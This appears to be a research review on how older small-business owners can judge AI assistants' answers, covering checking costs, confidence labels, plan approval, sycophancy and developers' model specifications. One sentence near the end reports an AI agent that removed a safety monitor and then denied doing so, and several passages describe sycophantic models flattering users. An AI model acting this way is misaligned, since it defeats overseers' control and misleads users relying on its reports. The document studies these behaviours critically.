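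| | Shop owner, unfamiliar rules | Upholsterer, her own trade |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the assistant | 38 | 13 |
| Disagreements in which the assistant is wrong | 4 | 9 |
| Assistant's errors that she shares | 6 | 1 |

If the shop owner checks all 38 disagreements, she will find four errors, about as many as if she had checked 38 random answers. The upholsterer will find nine by checking 13. So deciding first is most useful to an experienced owner dealing with a familiar subject, and it does little for someone who is guessing about a tax rule.

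### Links and explanations

A link to a source can make checking cheaper. In the earlier example, a $15 check against a possible $300 loss was worthwhile only when the assistant was wrong more than 6.25% of the time. If that check is a half-hour search, a link to the right paragraph could cut it to five minutes. The check would then cost $2.50 and be worthwhile when the assistant was wrong more than about 1% of the time.

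But if the link leads to a loosely related page that would reveal only one error in ten, the threshold rises to 8.3%, and the quick check is less worthwhile than the slow search. New York's chatbot gave a link like this when it supported its answer about tips with a page on reporting tips.

Sources can also mislead people who never open them. Yu and colleagues note that citations often make an answer more credible and may encourage too much trust. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that AI systems sometimes fabricate sources. Software can test whether a link works and whether a quoted passage appears on the page, but a person still has to judge whether the passage answers the question.

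An explanation is weaker evidence than a source because it comes from the same system as the answer. Ghosh and colleagues review research in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance or increased it, because people treated an explanation as a sign of competence. Bolding key passages is no substitute for a source either, since it made no significant difference to trust in the experiments on hospital instructions.

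### Confidence labels, accurate and inaccurate

An assistant could instead show how likely each answer is to be right. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that this helps only if the stated likelihood is accurate. They gave 20 logic puzzles to each of 184 people, whose average age was 29. After choosing an answer, each person saw a simulated AI system's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer.

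The advice was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice. On seven, the label was reversed. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with the suitable labels and by 2 with the reversed ones. Reversed labels made people more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice, and much more likely to keep a wrong answer when the advice was right.

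These figures probably exaggerate what an owner would experience. A real assistant may be overconfident, but its labels are unlikely to be consistently reversed. The suitable and reversed labels also appeared on different puzzles, which everyone did in the same order, so the puzzles may explain some of the gap.

Still, an accurate label could save an owner a lot of checking. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and the assistant marks 20 as doubtful. Eight of those 20 are wrong if the label is informative, but only two if it is no better than chance. Each check costs $15 and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $300.

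| What the owner checks | Cost of checks | Errors that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 10 | $3,000 |
| Everything | $1,500 | 2 | $2,100 |
| Doubtful answers, informative label | $300 | 3.6 | $1,380 |
| Doubtful answers, uninformative label | $300 | 8.4 | $2,820 |

For payroll, where an error costs $1,500, she should check every answer even with the informative label. Two of the 80 answers without a warning are wrong, so checking an answer without a warning saves $30 on average and costs $15.

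An owner can't tell which kind of label she has by looking at it. The company that makes the assistant could tell her by publishing how often the assistant's answers to tax questions were right at each confidence level.

### What older adults want to know

Older adults may dislike even accurate confidence scores. In *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people with mild cognitive impairment and 11 of their spouses or partners, all aged 65 to 78. Participants saw storyboards in which a household robot gave a reminder or an emergency alert and explained why. The robot cited an earlier conversation, a sensor reading, the person's recent activity or its own confidence, as in "I'm about 95% confident that I detected smoke".

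The confidence scores got the fewest favourable ratings for both reminders and alerts. One woman wanted to know what a score of 92% was based on. Participants preferred evidence they could observe, such as a smoke detector going off. Mathur, Rahman and Desai (*Who wants to be nagged by AI?*, 2026) likewise found that explanations based on current surroundings did better than those based on past conversations. Participants also wanted a short explanation first, with more detail on request, and plain facts without chat in an emergency.

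The objection may be more to the lack of a reason than to the number itself. Unlike the other three explanations, the score came with no evidence. One man suggested grouping the percentages into ranges, similar to the labels Fregosi and colleagues used.

Mathur, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, said in a university news release (2026) that younger people like numbers in explanations and tend to rely on them too much, while older adults trust them less. The interviews included no younger people, so they can't confirm an age difference. They also recorded what people found useful, not whether it helped them catch errors. If a score is accurate, someone who ignores it out of distrust loses useful information.

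For a tax question, the text of the rule is the equivalent of the smoke detector. These participants would probably be more satisfied with a dated quotation from the tax department than with the words "high confidence".

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested whether an assistant should give arguments for its answer when the user trusts it too little and against it when the user trusts it too much. They had about 30 lay people in each group answer science questions, and 20 doctors in each group make diagnoses. Each participant worked through 30 problems, learning the right answer after each one and then rating their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

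In some groups, people whose last trust rating was below 5 saw reasons why the AI's next answer might be right, which made them less likely to reject right answers. In other groups, people whose last trust rating was above 8 saw reasons why the next answer might be wrong, which made them less likely to accept wrong ones. Showing the same explanations all the time generally worked less well.

The researchers then tried both methods together with a real language model. The table shows cases where the participant's first answer differed from the model's.

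| | No explanation | Explanation matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

A weakness of these comparisons is that the explanations could affect how much people trusted the AI later, and therefore which people and questions counted as "low trust" or "high trust" in each group. With only 30 people per group, a few whose trust was often extreme could strongly influence the results.

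When trust in the AI was high, people who had to wait ten seconds before making a final decision relied on it more appropriately. Showing an "AI is thinking" message when trust was low did not help.

The method would be difficult to use in a shop. The owner would have to rate her trust after every answer, because the researchers could not reliably infer trust from how people used the AI. She would also rarely learn the right answer, so she would have less evidence for her ratings than the participants had.

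High trust is sometimes justified. If an assistant writes reminder letters almost perfectly, an owner who rates her trust in it at 9 out of 10 is right, and a list of reasons to doubt each letter would waste her time. It may be better to vary the explanation with how much harm an error could do, which software can often estimate from the subject of the question.

### Approving what an assistant plans to do

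An assistant that sends invoices or makes payments can show its plan first and wait for approval. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people aged 18 to 50, so it included no older adults. Participants used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, for six simulated tasks, and three of its six plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action as the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

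| Task completed correctly | Neither | Edit plan | Approve actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment (flawed plan) | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking (flawed plan) | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flight booking (correct plan) | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip planning (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

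People caught few of the errors when they reviewed the plan. The currency task called for two transactions, but the plan put both into one step and the assistant carried out only one. At least 80% of the people who could not edit this plan said they trusted it to produce the right result, but it never did. Even with editing, only about one person in eight or ten completed the task correctly. People's edits also made some correct plans wrong, most clearly in the alarm task.

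Approving individual actions helped with the trip because it let people see that the assistant had chosen an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even then, more than three-quarters failed. Getting involved in both stages also increased people's mental load.

The currency result may understate the participants' ability to check a plan. To spot the flaw, they had to know that each step could contain only one action. The tutorial explained this rule, and people editing a plan could look it up again, but no ordinary customer would know it. Still, an owner faces a similar difficulty whenever a plan looks sensible but the software will carry it out incorrectly.

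Asking people questions about an AI's plan might help them review it. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load. Questions about what would happen if a step changed worked less well, and asking both kinds brought no clear benefit. Yet people thought the questions about changed steps were more helpful, which is a reason not to design a screen for older adults from interviews alone.

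An owner could approve finished invoices instead of a plan to "bill all outstanding customers", so that she can check each customer's name, the amount and the date against what she knows. But checking 200 invoices at ten seconds each would take her 33 minutes, and she may soon be pressing "approve" without looking. The assistant could ask her about only the unusual invoices, such as one to a new customer or a second one for the same job, and hold the rest for an hour so that she can cancel them.

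### Small text, memory and extra steps

No trial has compared these methods among older business owners. The table shows where each method seems likely to cause trouble, based on how it works.

| Method | Small text | Memory load | Extra steps | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | Easy to miss below an answer | Low | None | She may stop reading it |
| Deciding first | Little to read | Low if her answer stays visible | One per question | Tiresome on trivial questions |
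| Linked source | Official pages can be hard to read on a phone | High if the source hides the answer | Opening and reading it | Poor links may put her off all links |
| Confidence label | Short enough to enlarge | Low | None | Means little if it is nearly always "high" |
| Explanation matched to trust | Adds a paragraph | She must weigh two arguments | Rating her trust each time | Less of a problem because it varies |
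| Plan approval | Long plans are hard to scan | High | At least one per task | Approval may become automatic |

The trial by Yu and colleagues provides a little evidence about the first row. The additions did not reduce understanding or make the screen feel harder to use, and they affected intention to check similarly in people with better and worse digital skills. But the screenshots used large, high-contrast text, and even so, a quarter of the people who were shown the source labels did not report noticing them moments later.

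The most serious problem with linked sources may be the demand they place on memory, which may also explain why older adults missed errors in the medication experiment. An owner who leaves the chat to read a tax page has to remember the answer while she reads. Showing the rule and the answer together would remove that difficulty.

### A screen for a sales-tax question

Suppose the shop owner starts delivering lamps and asks an assistant whether to charge sales tax on delivery. Her state has a 7% sales tax, which applies to delivery charges unless the invoice lists them separately. On a $200 lamp with $20 delivery, the tax is $14.00 if the invoice lists delivery separately and $15.40 if it doesn't. If she undercharges by $1.40 on 500 orders a year and an auditor notices after three years, she owes $2,100 before penalties.

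The screen could first ask the user what she does now, with large buttons for "tax it", "don't tax it" and "not sure". She could skip the question. If she answers, her choice stays on the screen so she can see at once whether the assistant's answer differs from hers.

The answer would then appear in one sentence: "Charge tax on delivery unless your invoice lists it separately." The relevant paragraph from the state tax department would appear directly below in the same size type, with the page's date and a link to the rest. Software would copy the paragraph from the official page so that the language model could not invent it.

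The assistant would show the label "Depends on your invoice" instead of a percentage and ask whether she lists delivery on its own line. This gives her a reason for the doubt and shows the assumption most likely to make the answer wrong for her. The screen would leave out the general disclaimer and include the tax department's phone number, which she could call if the paragraph didn't answer her question.

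Reading the paragraph might take two minutes of her time, worth $1. If reading it would reveal 80% of errors, it is worthwhile even if the assistant gets only one such question in 1,000 wrong. If she asked what to call her lamp sale, the screen would show only the answer, so the extra material would remain a sign that a mistake could be expensive.

If an older business owner asked the assistant to change her invoices, it would show her a sample invoice before and after the change, with the tax on each. She could compare tax amounts of $15.40 and $14.00 more easily than she could find a fault in a list of planned steps. The change would apply only to new invoices, and she could undo it.

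The quotation is the riskiest part of this screen, because a genuine paragraph about taxing lamps could make a wrong answer about delivery more convincing. A trial should therefore include wrong answers with real but irrelevant quotations. It should give half of a group of older owners this screen and the other half a plain one, then count both the wrong answers they accept and the right ones they reject.

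## Experiments on how the assistant speaks and behaves

An assistant's tone can affect whether people accept its answers. *The Decision to Verify* tested this with 199 people aged 19 to 78. Each answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Every question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants, chosen at random, saw neutral answers. The rest saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words, an opening "Amazing question!" and a closing offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

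When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people would choose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (*p* = .030). At that rate, someone with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral version would have a 58% chance of accepting one from the warm version. The researchers stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large (odds 1.9 times as high, *p* = .057). So warmth may have made people more willing to accept any answer, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

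The neutral chatbot scored 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one. The friendly opening and closing also made the warm answers longer, which could explain part of the effect. The evidence is also mixed. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025) found that politeness slightly improved people's ability to spot a chatbot's errors.

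### People who always check and people who never do

Participants in *The Decision to Verify* differed greatly in how often they checked the chatbot's answers. Of the 199, 82 visited an ordinary website for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and the other 54 did so for some. They were no more likely to look something up when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look, and the chatbot's warmth made no clear difference.

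The researchers conclude that checking depends mainly on the person. But every question carried the same 10 pence reward, so participants might reasonably have decided to check every answer or none. A business owner's questions differ in importance, from a window display to a payroll return, so she may check more selectively.

Visiting ordinary websites did not make people more accurate, probably because the researchers chose questions on which websites disagree. For example, many pages name elephants as the first animals to pass the mirror test, when the right answer is dolphins. For a question about overtime, a labour department's page should be more useful.

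People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and the researchers suggest consulting them to check answers. However, people were no more accurate on questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the higher accuracy may have more to do with the kind of person who consults a second AI than with the checking itself. A second assistant can also repeat the first one's mistake. In the earlier study of quiz teams, people gave up right answers more often when two AI systems agreed on a wrong one.

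Familiarity with AI terms helped people get the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, although it didn't make them check more. Feeling familiar with the subject made them less likely to get the right answer in those cases, perhaps because a plausible wrong answer matched something they half remembered.

The researchers did not analyse whether warmth affected older people differently. They left age out partly because older participants knew less about chatbots. But the correlation between age and chatbot knowledge was only −0.20, so age accounted for about 4% of the variation in that knowledge, and the researchers could have included both variables. Their data could still be used for a first test of whether a warm tone sways older people more, as socioemotional selectivity theory might predict.

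### An agreeable voice assistant for older adults

Mathur and colleagues studied tone among only older adults. They showed 70 Americans aged 60 to 83 storyboards in which a voice assistant called Robin gave household reminders and emergency alerts, then explained why. Half heard an agreeable Robin and half a less agreeable one.

| Median rating | Agreeable Robin | Less agreeable Robin |
|---|---|---|
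| Trust (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.35 |
| Reliance (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.45 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1–5) | 4.07 | 3.75 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 4.25 | 3.40 |
| Intention to adopt (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.25 |

Participants trusted the agreeable Robin more and said they would rely on it more, but they did not rate it as clearly more intelligent (*p* = .715). This raises a concern about calibration, because a pleasant manner is not evidence that a sick-pay rule is right. But Robin's accuracy never varied, so the higher trust could have been overtrust or a correction of undertrust. The study also measured reliance with a questionnaire, and participants did not have to act on what Robin said.

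For emergency alerts, the two versions did not differ significantly in trust or reliance. Mathur and colleagues suggest that clarity matters more than warmth in an emergency. With 35 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

Some participants found the less agreeable Robin judgmental and complained of "unnecessary digs". A plain, courteous assistant might have done better, so the results don't show that older people need a chatty one. More agreeable participants marked the less agreeable Robin down more, so people over 60 don't all want the same manner. Most participants had used voice assistants or chatbots before, unlike many older business owners.

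### Saying "I'm not sure"

An assistant can also state how confident it is in an answer. This helps only if its confidence is low mainly when it is wrong, its wording makes that low confidence clear, and the user takes notice.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, tested how people respond when an AI expresses doubt. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Overreliance on wrong answers fell but did not disappear. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. *The Decision to Verify* reports that people with AI answers in Kim's experiment also looked things up less often, and did worse, than people without them.

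Expressions of doubt can lead people to refuse right answers as well as wrong ones. In the example of the shop owner who accepted 8 wrong answers and 87 right ones, accepting a wrong answer costs $200 and refusing a right one costs $20. If hedging leads her to accept three fewer wrong answers, it saves $600, so it is worthwhile only if it also leads her to refuse fewer than 30 more right answers.

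In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in answers with the models' confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers. People overestimated how often the models' ordinary explanations were right. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' confidence, people's estimates improved, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

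Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. An owner who asks about overtime and gets six paragraphs may trust the answer more than two sentences with the same content, and she will need longer to check it. But cutting an answer to one line may remove an exception that applies to her, so it is better to cut praise, repetition and background than conditions.

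Models often sound sure when they are guessing because of how developers test and train them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting

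*t* / (1 − *t*)

points for each wrong answer. With *t* at 75%, a mistake costs three points. For the shop owner, accepting a wrong answer costs ten times as much as refusing a right one, so *t* / (1 − *t*) = 10 and *t* is about 91%. On that arithmetic, an assistant that is 80% sure of a payroll rule should tell her to look it up.

Newer models can decline to answer more often. On a test of obscure facts that OpenAI published alongside that paper in 2025, its older o4-mini model declined to answer 1% of questions and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. The two got almost the same share right (24% and 22%), so the newer model made fewer errors mainly because it declined more often.

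Such admissions are less likely when a model has overlooked a detail, because it then has no reason to hedge. *The Decision to Verify* was originally going to use questions that earlier models had got wrong, but current models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote harder ones, on which sources conflict or the exact wording matters. Asked which country has the most forest per person, chatbots sometimes named French Guiana, which is a French territory rather than a country. Chatbots can make the same kind of mistake on payroll questions, because federal, state and city rules may each appear to give the answer.

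### A general disclaimer and a specific doubt

A specific doubt is more useful to an owner than a general disclaimer like the one on New York's chatbot, which doesn't show her which answers to check. If the assistant says, "This depends on whether your state counts overtime by the day," she knows what to look up, so her check is faster and more likely to catch a mistake. She may also be able to settle the matter from what she already knows.

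OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is an earlier version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. On legal, medical and financial matters, it called for models to give information but not definitive advice, and to add a short disclaimer or recommend a professional. OpenAI classed a reply that contained only a disclaimer as a violation. In one example, a person gets dizzy on standing up, and the approved reply names the likely cause and lists the symptoms that would require a doctor. That is more useful than "consult a doctor" alone, because most people in that situation can tell whether they have those symptoms.

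When an assistant names one specific thing that could be wrong, it may imply that everything else is settled. An owner who confirms her state's rule could then overlook a mistake in the hourly rate.

### Agreement with nobody there to object

A sycophantic assistant agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were more likely to give in to an AI adviser that flattered them, but the researchers did not assign the flattery at random. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Across two experiments, 1,604 people considered interpersonal conflicts, and participants in one of the experiments discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less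 willing to make amends. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

That combination makes sycophancy hard for users to correct, because they prefer the advice that harms them. The conflicts were personal, but a quarrel with a supplier or a part-time employee is not very different.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found that agreeing with the user's opinions made an already friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust in it, but raised trust in a more reserved chatbot. So an owner who has learned to distrust gushing praise may still trust a reserved assistant too much when it agrees with their plans.

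Sycophancy matters more to an owner who works alone. Suppose her plan to open a second shop has a serious flaw, and any competent adviser has a 40% chance of noticing it and pointing it out. A sycophantic assistant points it out only 10% of the time. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the advisers notice problems independently.

| Who hears the plan | Chance that someone objects |
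|---|---|
| Candid assistant only | 40% |
| Sycophantic assistant only | 10% |
| Three colleagues and a candid assistant | 87% |
| Three colleagues and a sycophantic assistant | 81% |

The sycophantic assistant lowers the chance of an objection by six percentage points in the larger firm and by 30 points for the owner on her own. She may also take its agreement as the second opinion she lacks.

Sycophancy complicates the earlier suggestion that an owner should record her own answer before seeing the assistant's. If the software passes her answer to the model, the model may agree with it, and she won't see a disagreement that should have prompted her to check the answer. The software should hide her answer from the model until the model has replied.

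She can also ask for the three best reasons not to open the shop. A model will give three reasons even if the plan is good, so she should judge them by whether they contain something she can check, such as the rent per square foot or how many weeks she could pay two sets of wages.

### What developers want from their models

Developers now publish documents about how assistants should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the company's Spec on 29 October 2026. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026.

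OpenAI's updated Model Spec is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty. A user can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

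*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese report on the text of OpenAI's Model Spec, describes the Spec's guidance on dependence. If someone who has said they want to learn a skill asks the model to do the work, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose. It should not answer a request for help with an unwanted lecture, and it should encourage people's relationships with others without replacing them.

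| | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2026) | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Be truthful, and don't guess at what people want to hear | Don't tell even white lies, and be tactful without being misleading |
| Uncertainty | Be truthful about what the model is uncertain of | Express neither more nor less confidence than the model has |
| Dependence | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act | Don't foster reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection |
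| Excess caution | Don't give unwanted lectures | Don't add needless caveats |

The two companies largely agree on these points, but their approaches to dependence could lead to different replies. Suppose an owner has let an assistant do her payroll for two years and can no longer do it herself. Under Anthropic's test, the model must consider whether she would, on reflection, approve of relying on it this way. She might well, just as many owners are content never to learn what their accountant does. Under OpenAI's guidance, the reply depends largely on whether she has ever said she wants to learn.

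OpenAI also warns against a model that decides for itself what a person "really" wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that treats this as one danger and aiming for immediate approval as the other. The model should raise facts the person may have overlooked but leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, says the Spec sets rules for action, whereas the constitution emphasises character. He also criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are obvious, so they give the model little guidance on hard cases.

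### What the models do

A developer's published aims are weak evidence of how its models behave. In February 2025, OpenAI wanted its models to act as "a firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise" (The Decoder, *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode*). Two months later, it had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so training a model on immediate approval can make it sycophantic even if the developer doesn't intend it.

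OpenAI has since measured how well its models follow an earlier version of the Spec. Its alignment blog reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%. These figures cover everything in the Spec, including personality and tone, so they don't show how often a model misstates its confidence or gives in to a user. The test questions may also differ from those a small-business owner asks, so the answers she gets could break the rules more or less often than the scores suggest.

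In an excerpt that Willison posted in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. It described these two subjects as exceptions among the kinds of personal guidance it examined. Business plans might be more like relationships, because owners are emotionally invested in them, or more like subjects with factual answers.

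OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week before the Spec's release, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A small shop is a very different setting, but an owner who lets an assistant send bills has a similar reason to check the sent messages as well as the assistant's account of them.

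She would benefit more from knowing how often the model raises a specific doubt when its payroll answers are wrong, how often it does so when they are right, and how often it drops a right answer when the user objects. Neither company's overall aims can substitute for those figures.

### Whether to adapt to the user's age

An assistant could speak differently to a 66-year-old than to a 30-year-old. The main argument for this is that many people never change the default settings, and a beginner may not know that she can ask for one step at a time or a shorter answer. Since processing speed declines with age and older adults have less experience with AI, an assistant that knew a user was 66 could offer that help without being asked. Developers already treat some users differently by age. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's Spec has extra principles for users aged 13 to 17.

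But age is a crude guide to what an adult needs. If the intelligence test scores in each of Winter and colleagues' age groups follow bell curves of equal width, about 16% of people in their late sixties score higher on speed than the average for the age group that did best on that ability, as do about 37% on working memory and 49% on verbal ability. Using simpler words for everyone over 65 would therefore address a problem that most of them don't have.

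Simplifying an assistant's speech for older users could also insult them. Psychologists use the word "elderspeak" for the slow, simple, high-pitched way some people talk to older adults. Kemper and Harden (1999) tested its features separately in *Experimentally disentangling what's beneficial about elderspeak from what's not*. Older adults followed instructions better when speakers used fewer subordinate clauses and explained more. Short sentences, slow speech and a high pitch did not help, and listeners reported more trouble communicating. The changes that helped would probably help readers of any age.

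Age-based caution could also cause underreliance. If an assistant added more warnings to every answer it gave older owners, they might reject more correct answers. If it guessed a user's age from spelling or a mention of grandchildren, it could treat a 45-year-old grandmother as frail. The October 2026 Spec requires models to distinguish what a user has said from what the model has inferred, which is a good rule to apply here.

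The assistant could instead adapt to the stakes and to what people ask for. It would give a source and state a specific doubt when answering a payroll question, whatever the user's age, and do neither when writing a window-display caption. Anyone could ask for larger type, fewer steps or a plainer tone, and the assistant would remember. The Spec already sets this as a goal for models, so that people don't have to repeat their preferences.

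In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse later asks for a chocolate cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order without comment and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception. Similarly, a business owner could ask an assistant never to file a payroll return until she has compared it with last month's. If she is later in a hurry and tells it to file one, it should remind her of that request and let her decide.

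This approach misses people who don't realise that an assistant can be wrong, because they won't ask for help checking it. Adjusting to the stakes partly makes up for that, since it doesn't depend on a request. An assistant could also ask every new user the same short question about how much detail they want. Age should affect the content of an answer when a rule depends on it, as with some pension contributions, but that is no reason to change the tone.

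No study in this section compared an assistant that adapts to the user's age with one that adapts to the stakes. On present evidence, adapting to stakes and requests seems better, because the assistant can help the people who need it without guessing who they are.

### Two replies to a payroll question

Suppose the 66-year-old shop owner writes that her part-timer worked 44 hours in the week before Christmas at $16 an hour, and adds, "She's only part-time, so I don't owe overtime, do I?" An assistant might reply:

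> What a great question, and how kind of you to look after your staff! You're right that she's part-time, so her normal rate should be fine for all 44 hours. Payroll rules can be complicated and AI can make mistakes, so please check with a qualified professional.

Or it might reply:

> You probably do. US overtime law counts the hours worked in a week, and part-timers aren't exempt. At $16 an hour, you'd owe $640 for the first 40 hours and $96 for the other four. Did she work all 44, or do they include paid leave? Leave doesn't count towards the 40. Which state are you in? Some have stricter rules.

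The first reply is friendly but wrong. It repeats the owner's mistaken belief, and its disclaimer would have been the same if the answer had been right. If she follows it, she will pay $704 instead of $736. The $32 difference is small, but she may repeat the mistake every busy week until someone complains.

In the second reply, the assistant contradicts her at once and gives a figure she can compare with the payslip. It also asks for two facts that she knows and it doesn't. The tone isn't cold, but the reply contains no praise.

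The answer still omits that federal overtime law may not cover a very small local firm with annual sales below $500,000, depending on what its employees do. The precise sums and sensible questions make that omission harder to notice, and they would also make a wrong answer more convincing. A fair test of the two styles would therefore need a right and a wrong version of each.

Nothing in the second reply depends on the owner's age. If she had asked for one question at a time, the assistant could ask about the paid leave first and then ask for her state, as it would for a 30-year-old who made the same request.
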